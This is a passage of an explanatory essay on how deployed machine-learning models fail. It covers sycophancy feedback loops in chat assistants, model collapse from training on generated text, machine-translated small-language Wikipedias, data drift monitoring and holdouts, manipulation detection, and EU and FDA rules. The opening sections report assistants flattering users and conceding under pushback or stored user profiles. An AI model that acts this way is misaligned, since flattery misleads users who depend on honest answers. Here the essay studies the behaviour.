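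Few real users would argue about one fact for 25 turns, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. The experiment also doesn't isolate the feedback loop, because by turn 20 the conversation contains more objections from the user and more half-concessions from the model, and either could explain the collapse. Researchers could measure the effect of the half-concessions by replacing them with firm answers and then continuing the conversation.

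Memory can carry the effect from one conversation to the next. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user placed just before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when the conversation was with a different user, while a long neutral text lowered it slightly.

Suppose a user mentions that she may leave her job to trade shares, and the assistant praises her courage. Encouraged, she talks about the plan as settled, and the assistant stores that she is committed to it. Its next answer then assumes she is committed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured only the last step of this loop, because they wrote the stored information in advance. Their experiment did not test whether flattering answers change what the assistant stores.

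### Model collapse

In the second loop, which doesn't depend on user approval, people publish text that a model wrote, and developers collect it along with human writing to train the next model. This breaks the environmental assumption that text on the web is a sample of how people write.

Shumailov and colleagues examined the extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second model on the first one's output, and repeated this for several generations. Later models made more and more errors, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. The output loses rare content first and eventually bears little resemblance to the original data.

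A single bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. Draw 100 values from a normal distribution, calculate their mean and variance, and use these to define a new normal distribution. Then draw 100 values from the new one and repeat. The variance of a sample around its own mean is slightly too small on average, because the mean has adapted to those 100 values. For n values,

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

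With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original.

Most runs end up even lower than the average, which is raised by a few lucky runs in which the variance stayed high. In a typical run, only about 13% remains. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance, as statisticians often do, keeps the average at 100%, but the typical run still falls to about 36%. The biased formula is therefore not the only cause. Each generation also adds random error, and the next generation is fitted to data that includes it.

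The centre of the distribution also drifts, and after 100 generations it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started. The final model therefore produces a narrow range of values around the wrong centre.

Larger samples lose variance much more slowly. With a million values per generation, over 99.99% of the expected variance would remain after 100 generations. But rare items can still vanish from a large sample. If a word occurs in one sentence in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 sentences will miss it 37% of the time. A model that learns only from those sentences will never use the word, so it can't reappear in later generations.

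### Keeping the original data

In the bell-curve example, all earlier data is discarded at each generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected to this assumption in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They proved that in linear regression, a simple type of model, the error grows without limit if each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but stays below a fixed bound if the output is added to that data. Their experiments with small language models and image models were consistent with this result.

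The bell curve shows why. Keep the original 100 values, add 100 from each new model, and always fit the next model to the whole pool. By generation k the pool contains 100k values, of which only 100 are new, and the expected loss of variance is one part in 100k². The total loss over all generations is therefore about

(1/100) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = (1/100) × π²/6 ≈ 1.6%

The expected variance stays above 98% of the original no matter how many generations follow, even though the human share of the pool shrinks toward zero. New values can shift the pool less and less because they are added to all the data already in it.

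A growing pool also takes increasing computing power to process, so developers with a fixed budget might instead train each model on a random sample from the pool. For the bell curve with samples of 100, about 97% of the variance would remain. Kazdan and colleagues, in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025), found that the error with this method was higher than with the full pool but also levelled off.

### Which assumption fits real training

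Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analysed a third possibility, in which new human text keeps arriving. Let P* be the way people write, P₀ the way the first model writes, and λ the share of model-written text in each new training set. If each model learns its training data perfectly, then after t rounds

P_t − P* = λ^t × (P₀ − P*)

With 90% model text and 10% fresh human text, the distance from human writing shrinks by a tenth each round, so a tenth of the original distance is left after 22 rounds. A small but steady supply of human text is thus enough for convergence. We would not expect this from the earlier condition for retraining, given how strongly the model influences its data.

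Recovery is much slower if developers also keep all the old model text. If 10% of the added text is still human-written, the distance falls in proportion to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Keeping old data therefore protects a good model from collapse, but it also preserves a bad model's mistakes.

Hardt assumes unlimited data, so his formula leaves out the sampling error that causes collapse in the bell-curve example. Without fresh human text, his model does not change. Hardt explains how human text corrects an existing error, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain why new errors need not build up.

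In English and other widely used languages, new training data are more likely to be added to old data than to replace them. As Hardt notes, developers rarely discard data, and people continue to write. Developers also select which model text to use. They can run generated code or check generated arithmetic and keep only what works, which adds information that the model's output did not contain. Total collapse of the kind Shumailov and colleagues produced is therefore unlikely in these languages.

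A bounded error may still be serious, though. Dohmatob and colleagues argue in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that if even a small share of the training data stays synthetic, adding more of the same mixture can stop improving the model. The reassuring results also assume a good initial supply of human text, which many languages lack.

### Wikipedia in small languages

Wikipedia has editions in more than 300 languages, and anyone can add articles to them, even in a language they don't speak. For some languages, Wikipedia is among the largest collections of text online. Someone who wants to help can machine-translate an English article and publish the result, and few readers will be able to notice the mistakes.

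Jacob Judah's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes Wikipedia editions that contain many machine-translated articles. Kenneth Wehr, who took over the Greenlandic edition, found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of its roughly 1,500 articles, and that many came from machine translation. He deleted most of them and later asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed. Volunteers for four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations.

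Developers also train models on Wikipedia. Google, for example, trained an early multilingual model on the editions in 104 languages. So the first two steps of the loop are documented: machine translations get into these editions, and such editions get into training data.

The last step, that those articles make later translation programs worse, is an inference. It is plausible because a program with little other text to learn from will copy the errors in what it has. But a translation program for Greenlandic would be poor anyway, given how little Greenlandic text exists, and nobody can tell from its mistakes alone what caused them. To find out, a developer could train one version with the suspect articles and one without, then ask native speakers to compare the translations.

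People can also add bad text to a small Wikipedia edition without using machine translation. In 2020 a Reddit user revealed that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia, often by replacing English words with Scots ones from an online dictionary. Training a language model on those articles could introduce errors, just as training on machine translations can, but it would not create a feedback loop because the articles contained no model output.

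If the loop does operate, it will probably cause a lasting error rather than a collapse. Suppose a language has one million words of text by native speakers, and volunteers add nine million words of machine translation that get a certain verb ending wrong 30% of the time. A model trained on all ten million words will get the ending wrong 27% of the time. If people then publish ten million words from that model, the error rate in the pool will still be 27%. The next model trained on the pool will make the error about as often as the first, and nothing in the loop will correct it.

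Keeping the original data doesn't help much here, because they make up only a tenth of the pool. If native speakers write another million correct words while the model's ten million appear, the error rate falls only to 25.7%. Deleting all the machine text would bring the error rate to zero, but it would leave just two million words to learn from, and someone who can read the language would first have to identify the machine-written articles.

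## How the cases compare, and how to detect which assumption has failed

The eight cases differ in how soon anyone could have noticed the error, and in what retraining on recent data does to it.

| Case | Assumption | What broke it | When the error showed | Effect of retraining on recent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | Police record the same proportion of crime everywhere | Patrols that the software directed | Possibly never, in police records alone | Strengthens the error where officers' own discoveries dominate |
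| Recommenders | Clicks and plays reveal preferences | Pages that an earlier model filled | Possibly never, in click data alone | Made simulated users too alike |
| Hospital risk scores | The same signs carry the same risk as in the training data | COVID-19, and treatment that alerts prompted | Within weeks for COVID-19; treatment effects can stay hidden | Can adapt to a new disease, but can also make treated patients look safe |
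| Google Flu Trends | A given share of flu searches goes with the same share of doctor visits | A new virus, then news coverage or a redesigned search page | One to two weeks later, with the official figures | Regular correction would have roughly halved the error |
| Zillow Offers | Price trends continue and errors average out | Slower price growth, and probably owners who knew more | About two and a half months later, at resale | Follows a turn in the market late and leaves adverse selection in place |
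| Phone-based credit scores | People use their phones as they did before anyone scored them | People who learned the rule | Within a week in the experiment; a lender would wait for repayments | Helped for about four rounds in a simulation, then lost accuracy |
| Reviews, streams and web pages | Each signal is sincere and independent | Paid reviewers, bots and planted text | Often weeks after a campaign had ended | Carries false records into the next model |
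| Chat assistants | Approval measures helpfulness, and web text shows how people write | Users who like agreement, and published model output | Within days for the flattery of April 2025; unknown for web text | Can reward more flattery and copy errors, unless other signals or human text correct them |

### Why retraining repairs some failures and worsens others

Retraining fits the model to the latest data, whatever produced them. Suppose a shop's sales of one kettle double within a month, which could happen for several reasons that look the same in the sales figures. If a cold winter has made people want kettles, a retrained ranking will rightly move it up. If sales doubled because the ranking had put the kettle first, retraining will keep it there on evidence that the ranking created. If the seller paid for the extra sales, retraining will give him the place he wanted.

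How often to retrain also depends on the cause. Frequent retraining usually helps against drift because the model spends less time out of date. But retraining every week lets a manipulator see each week which tricks worked.

Feedback loops have an important exception. Hardt proves that retraining can settle on what people actually like even when the model's own influence is much stronger. Suppose the time people spend on a video depends partly on its quality q and partly on the model's prediction f, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently:

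watch time = αq + βf

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the prediction affects watch time nine times as much as quality does. Each retrained model predicts the watch time observed under the previous model. Suppose video A has a quality of 10 minutes and video B 12, but the first model predicts 12 for A and 10 for B. After one retraining, the predictions are 11.8 and 10.2. The error shrinks by a tenth with each retraining, and after the seventh, B has the higher prediction.

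The same thing does not happen with police patrols, because Hardt's proof requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data. If the platform never shows a video, it gets no watch time to correct its prediction for that video, so it still needs some exploration.

If β is above 1, the predictions grow without limit unless developers penalise large ones. With a penalty of strength δ, the update becomes

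new prediction = (αq + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

For β = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the distance to the final value shrinks by a fifth each round, but the predictions settle at only a third of the true quality. They can still produce a ranking, which requires only the right order, but a hospital could not use them because doctors need to know a patient's actual risk.

Even the order can be wrong if some items respond more strongly to promotion than others. Without a penalty, a prediction settles at αq/(1 − β). If two equally good videos both have an αq of one minute, but β is 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other, their predictions settle at 10 and 5 minutes.

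### Are the three failures really one?

Kehrenberg and colleagues count adversarial attacks as a form of performative prediction. An attacker looks for the smallest change r to an input x that makes a particular model give a different output:

h_θ(x + r) ≠ h_θ(x)

The most effective change r to an input depends on the model's parameters θ, since a change that fools one model may not fool another. The altered inputs therefore follow a distribution D(θ) that depends on which model is deployed, which is the defining feature of performative prediction.

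The defences also correspond. In adversarial training, developers alter examples to fool the current model, train the model on the altered examples, and repeat. Kehrenberg and colleagues equate this with retraining in small steps on the data each model brings about. They also compare a robust model, which stays accurate under attack, with a performatively stable one.

If we extend the notation to D_t(θ), for data that depend on both time and the model, drift is the case in which θ has no effect. Fybish and Susnjak partly unify the cases. They classify strategic behaviour as an "adversarial feedback loop", but keep shifts that the model causes separate from those with an outside cause.

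The formula is correct, but an operator also needs to know what the people who generate the data want. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest route that it jams. The system can offer several routes and let drivers pick one at random, because drivers aren't trying to defeat it. In lending, offering several ways to qualify for a loan would only give a fraudster more to try.

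Attackers also adapt faster and remember what happened on earlier attempts. In the basic theory, the world's response to a model doesn't depend on the models that came before it. That may be adequate for shoppers, whose habits change slowly, but a fraudster can test a lender's model dozens of times in a day and use each rejection to choose the next attempt. Later versions of the theory let the response depend on the past, but they still require some description of how the world responds, and an attacker has a reason to make that description wrong.

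Each failure also calls for a different treatment of the data. After drift, old records are genuine but out of date, so developers should give them less weight. In a feedback loop, the records are genuine but unevenly collected, so developers should reweight them to correct the imbalance. If manipulation has produced false records, developers should remove them. An operator who knows only that the data follow D_t(θ) can't tell which treatment to use.

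D(θ) also does not cover every manipulation, because someone who plants documents on the web before a developer has trained any model is not responding to θ.

Kehrenberg and colleagues suspect that their field's definition is too broad. If voters react to an election forecast, a forecaster could in principle model that reaction and publish a more accurate number. They advise against this because a forecast should be simple enough to audit and free of attempts to manipulate voters. They ask whether a narrower definition could cover almost only problems where the field's methods are the best choice.

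The three names are therefore worth keeping, although some behaviour falls between them. A borrower who builds up savings because a lender rewards it has changed her data on purpose, but she hasn't deceived anyone.

### Comparing new inputs with the training data

The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its predictions with what happened, but outcomes can take a long time to arrive. In *Challenges in Live Monitoring of Machine Learning Systems*, Baier and Dragiev describe a payment provider that has a few hundred milliseconds to decide whether an online shopper may pay after delivery, though it can take weeks to find out whether she paid. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for bank loans in which the wait is 12 months.

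Operators therefore start with the inputs, which are available immediately. In Baier and Dragiev's scheme, a program regularly takes the last n requests and measures how far the distribution of each input is from its distribution in the training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, an engineer gets an alert.

Banks most often measure the distance with the population stability index (PSI). They divide the values of an input into groups and compare each group's share in the training data, q_j, with its share now, P_j:

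PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j)

Suppose that a shop's training data consisted of 50% kitchenware, 30% clothing and 20% electronics, and that recent orders are 40%, 30% and 30%. The three terms are

- kitchenware: (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022
- clothing: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30/0.30) = 0
- electronics: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041

The PSI is therefore about 0.06. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one, so this shift would not set off an alarm.

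The change in the mix of orders could still do harm. If the model is wrong for 5% of kitchenware orders, 10% of clothing orders and 30% of electronics orders, the change has raised the overall error rate from 11.5% to 14%. The PSI doesn't reflect which groups the model predicts poorly.

More seriously, the PSI does not detect concept drift. In the first section's example, buyers returned a jacket more often after the manufacturer changed its cut. If the shop sells the same mix of products as before, P_j equals q_j in every group, so every term of the sum is zero and the PSI is 0 however many jackets come back.

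Methods of this kind can also raise false alarms. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that they need no outcomes but may detect shifts that don't affect overall performance. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender runs credit checks on the whole population for a marketing campaign, everyone gains an enquiry and seems riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

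Engineers should also check for faults in their own data before they conclude that customers have changed. Baier and Dragiev mention software that starts sending prices in cents instead of euros. Retraining on such data would build the fault into the model.

Other faults are harder to see. If a database table stops updating, the inputs calculated from it may keep the same distribution. Checks on single inputs can also miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose half of all orders are expensive and half come from new customers. If regular customers used to place most of the expensive orders and new customers now do, both shares are still 50%, but the model now receives many orders of a kind that used to be rare.

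### Alarms when nothing has changed

Engineers learn to ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 inputs. Each day's records came from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. With ten groups and an alarm level of 0.2, the PSI set off alarms on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on about 12 days at 150, on fewer than two at 200, and on none at 300 or more.

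The reason is that small samples differ from the training data by chance. According to a result that du Pisanie and colleagues cite, a rescaled PSI follows a known statistical distribution when nothing has changed. If the training set is large, the average PSI is then roughly

(number of groups − 1) / number of new records

For ten groups and 50 records this is 0.18, already close to the alarm level. With a dozen such inputs, at least one will exceed 0.2 almost every day. Singh found more alarms than this approximation predicts, perhaps because the approximation works poorly when some groups are nearly empty. An operator needs to know the sample size to interpret a fixed level of 0.1 or 0.2.

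Other methods also raise more false alarms when they test many inputs. If an engineer tests 14 independent inputs every day and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, 51% of days will have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^14). A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests.

Singh's tables show identical alarm counts with and without this correction, although Singh reports that it greatly reduced false alarms. The supposedly uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30. Without correction, it should have raised one on about half the days, so the software may have already applied a correction. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what the correction achieves.

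When Singh gradually shifted people's ages in the data by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the change on up to 90% of days. Another popular method, maximum mean discrepancy, raised almost no false alarms but detected almost nothing at its default settings.

Very large samples create the reverse problem, because almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example in which the share of men among a bank's 100,000 customers has risen from 50% to 50.5% since the bank built its model. The change is significant on a standard test (p = 0.15%) but too small to justify rebuilding the model.

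They suggest a measure that is easier to interpret, the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each group. For the shop above, the overlap is 40% + 30% + 20% = 90%, so a tenth of orders have moved to a different group. A manager can understand that figure without knowing statistics, but it doesn't measure outcomes either.

Choosing how many recent records to compare involves a similar compromise. Baier and Dragiev simulated an input whose average dropped from 100 to 90. Windows of 10 or 100 records picked up the drop quickly but also gave high distances when nothing had changed. A window of 1,000 was stable but slow. They recommend the smallest window that keeps distances low on unchanged data. For inputs that vary over the day, they compare 2 p.m. records with 2 p.m. records from earlier days, so that the daily pattern doesn't look like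 drift.

### Checking predictions once outcomes arrive

Concept drift shows up only in outcomes. If a bank expects five of 100 customers to default and eight do, the difference could easily be chance, since the standard deviation is about 2.2 customers. Among 10,000 customers, 800 defaults instead of 500 would be unmistakable.

The shop has to compare orders of the same age. Suppose customers return 20% of orders, but half of the returns take more than two weeks. Orders from two weeks ago will show a return rate of only 10%, which a careless analyst will mistake for a real fall in returns. The simplest solution is to count only orders whose return period has ended.

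An analyst can also use outcomes to tell which kind of drift has occurred. In the first section's example, a shift in orders from kitchenware to clothing raised the model's overall error from 8% to 17%. The analyst can calculate that 17% from each category's old error rate and the new mix of orders. If the observed error is also 17%, the new mix explains the whole increase. If it is 25%, the other eight points come from higher error rates within the categories, and the analyst should look there for a change such as the recut jacket.

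This comparison identifies the kind of change but not its cause. It also assumes that the outcome data is sound, but an alert that saved a patient's life counts as a false alarm, and a fake five-star review counts as a satisfied customer.

### Holdouts that separate a loop from drift

In the video example, the platform can measure the feedback loop from its retraining history alone. A's predictions go from 12 to 11.8 to 11.62, so the changes are −0.20 and −0.18. Dividing the second change by the first gives 0.9, which is β. Hardt proves that two updates are enough in this model.

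But the method fails if the world drifts at the same time. Suppose viewers lose a little interest in A before the second retraining, so that αq falls from 1 minute to 0.9. The third prediction is then 11.52, and the ratio is 0.28/0.20, or 1.4. The platform would conclude that it has a runaway loop, although the model's influence hasn't changed.

A randomised holdout, a group of customers who see no recommendations, can distinguish drift from a feedback loop. Suppose camping gear made up 10% of purchases when a shop trained its recommender, and now makes up 15% among customers who see recommendations. If the share is also 15% in the holdout, the cause lies outside the recommender, and retraining on recent purchases makes sense. If it is still 10% in the holdout, the recommendations caused the increase. If it is 12%, two points of the increase came from outside and three from the recommender.

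The shop needs about 700 purchases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 15%. It should assign customers rather than visits to the groups, since a customer who sees recommendations on Monday may still act on them on Tuesday. The holdout's pages also must not use bestseller lists that the other customers' purchases have shaped. The shop can replace the holdout customers every few months to spread the disadvantage, but then it can't measure effects that take years to appear.

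When nobody would otherwise check a system's decisions, people can audit a random sample of them. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses software that could clear normal X-rays without a radiologist. This would rule out the usual audits of disagreements between readers, and the article suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal.

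Such an audit has to be fairly large. If radiologists read 1,000 of 100,000 cleared X-rays and find no missed disease, the true rate of missed disease could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 patients. If they read 10,000 and still found none, the upper limit would fall to about 30 patients.

### Looking for manipulation

Holdouts are less reliable against manipulation because fake accounts can end up in either group. A platform can instead look for patterns that honest users would rarely produce. If two products each have 200 reviewers, drawn independently from a million customers, the expected number of people who reviewed both is 200 × 200 / 1,000,000, or 0.04, so thirty shared reviewers can't be chance. That overlap may be harmless if the products are a tent and a lantern, but it is suspicious if they are a lantern and a face cream.

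This kind of anomaly detection works until manipulators learn which patterns trigger it. Michael Smith, for example, avoided sudden jumps in any one song's plays by spreading his bots' streams over thousands of songs. New products and sudden fashions can also trigger alarms, so an alarm should lead to an investigation rather than automatic deletion.

Seeded checks measure how much a filter misses. Staff write, say, 100 fake reviews for dummy products that customers can't see, and count how many the filter flags. If it flags 60, and the platform confirms and deletes 6,000 other fake reviews in the same month, the true total for that month was probably around 10,000. The estimate will be too low if professional sellers hide their fakes better than the staff do, so the seeded reviews have to imitate current methods.

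A platform can also test whether an input is changing in response to the scoring rule. Suppose sellers' product descriptions are getting longer, and the ranking rewards length. The platform can stop rewarding length for a random half of sellers. A general fashion for long descriptions would continue in both halves, whereas gaming should fade in the half that is no longer rewarded, once sellers notice the change. In the Kenyan experiment, three-quarters of the estimated changes in phone use went in the direction that a public rule rewarded, which ordinary drift would be unlikely to produce.

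### How well monitoring works in practice

The recent evidence comes mainly from healthcare, and it covers whether models are monitored more than whether monitoring catches failures. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of hospitals with machine learning models evaluated and monitored them after introduction. The share that checked the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a hospital that checked its models once a year could presumably have answered yes.

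*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that hundreds of hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Clinicians see one alert at a time, so they cannot easily judge how accurate a model is across thousands of patients.

Users notice gross failures. Nurses in Michigan complained about too many sepsis alerts, council staff in Bristol lost confidence in the police's risk scores, and ChatGPT's users complained about its flattery. Complaints are therefore worth counting alongside the statistics, although they won't reveal a feedback loop that makes a model look good.

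*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that studies of drift in clinical AI typically address individual aspects of monitoring, and that only a few recent reports describe monitoring in practice. Without more of these reports, nobody can say what proportion of real failures the monitoring methods detect, or how early.

Detection also depends on who is responsible for it. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that people who work with these models commonly knew of drift and of models that failed for particular groups of patients. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* says that many institutions use AI without a monitoring system they can sustain. It recommends making someone responsible for monitoring and setting "stop rules" for taking a model out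 of use.

### Writing an assumption down so that someone can check it

A monitor needs something definite to check, but Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* that assumptions about a system's surroundings often remain implicit, for example in the choice of training data. They worked with Siemens engineers on software that detects cooling faults in electric motors, and together they drew a diagram of causes and effects based on the engineers' knowledge of motors.

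The diagram implied that a motor's vibration should not depend on the temperature of the room. A program can check this by tracking the correlation between the two and raising an alarm if it exceeds a set level. An alarm would mean that the motor's surroundings no longer match the diagram, even if both measurements look normal on their own. Heyn and colleagues present this as a proposal and leave open how reliable such monitors are in practice.

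A usable record of an assumption has five parts: the statement, a measure, a threshold, an owner and a fallback. For the online shop, the records might look like this:

| Statement | Measure | Threshold | Owner | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers act independently | Share of a product's new reviewers who have also reviewed the same three unrelated products | 5% | Fraud team | Leave the new reviews out of the ranking and the training data until someone has checked them |
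| Old reviews still describe the product | Average of the last 50 reviews, compared with earlier ones | Half a star lower | Catalogue team | Rank the product on its last 50 reviews |
| Purchases show what customers like, whatever the page put first | Number of the ten bestsellers that are also among the holdout's ten bestsellers | Fewer than seven | Ranking team | Train on the holdout's purchases, or weight purchases by the chance of exposure |
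| Orders resemble the training data | Weekly PSI of product categories, on at least 1,000 orders | 0.1 | Data team | Check the data feed, then retrain |

The thresholds are illustrative, and the shop should test each one on past data before relying on it. In the second row, for example, if single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 stars, the average of 50 ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.18. A drop of half a star will then happen by chance in roughly one product in 300, so a shop with 10,000 such products would get about 33 false alarms each time it checked them all. It could instead wait for 100 reviews, or check only products near the top of the ranking, where a mistake affects more customers.

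The fallback must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. If the alarm in the third row goes off, a plain bestseller list is a poor replacement for the learned ranking, even though it seems simple and safe, because it relies even more directly on purchases that the page influenced. Retraining is a similarly poor response to an alarm in the first row, because it would bring in the reviews that the fraud team is checking.

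### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with all three failures, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include most systems that score people's creditworthiness, some that assess a person's risk of offending, and much medical software, but not ordinary shop rankings.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifetime. If a system continues to learn after its release, its developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The article also requires appropriate measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model err.

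A model that stays fixed between releases arguably does not continue to learn, so the wording may not cover it, even though the data for each new version can contain the same loop.

Article 72 partly fills this gap. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which seems to cover two hospital models that change each other's data.

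These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI in medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change, but with a predetermined change control plan it can get approval for specified changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks.

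Such a plan makes it easier to retrain a model that has drifted, but it protects against a feedback loop only if the test data can reveal the loop's effects. If the test patients survived because of the old model's alerts, a new model that underestimates their risk could pass the test.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect drift and respond to it. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, the FDA and the European authorities stress continued monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance. Manufacturers therefore largely decide for themselves whether to watch only the inputs, wait for outcomes or run a holdout.
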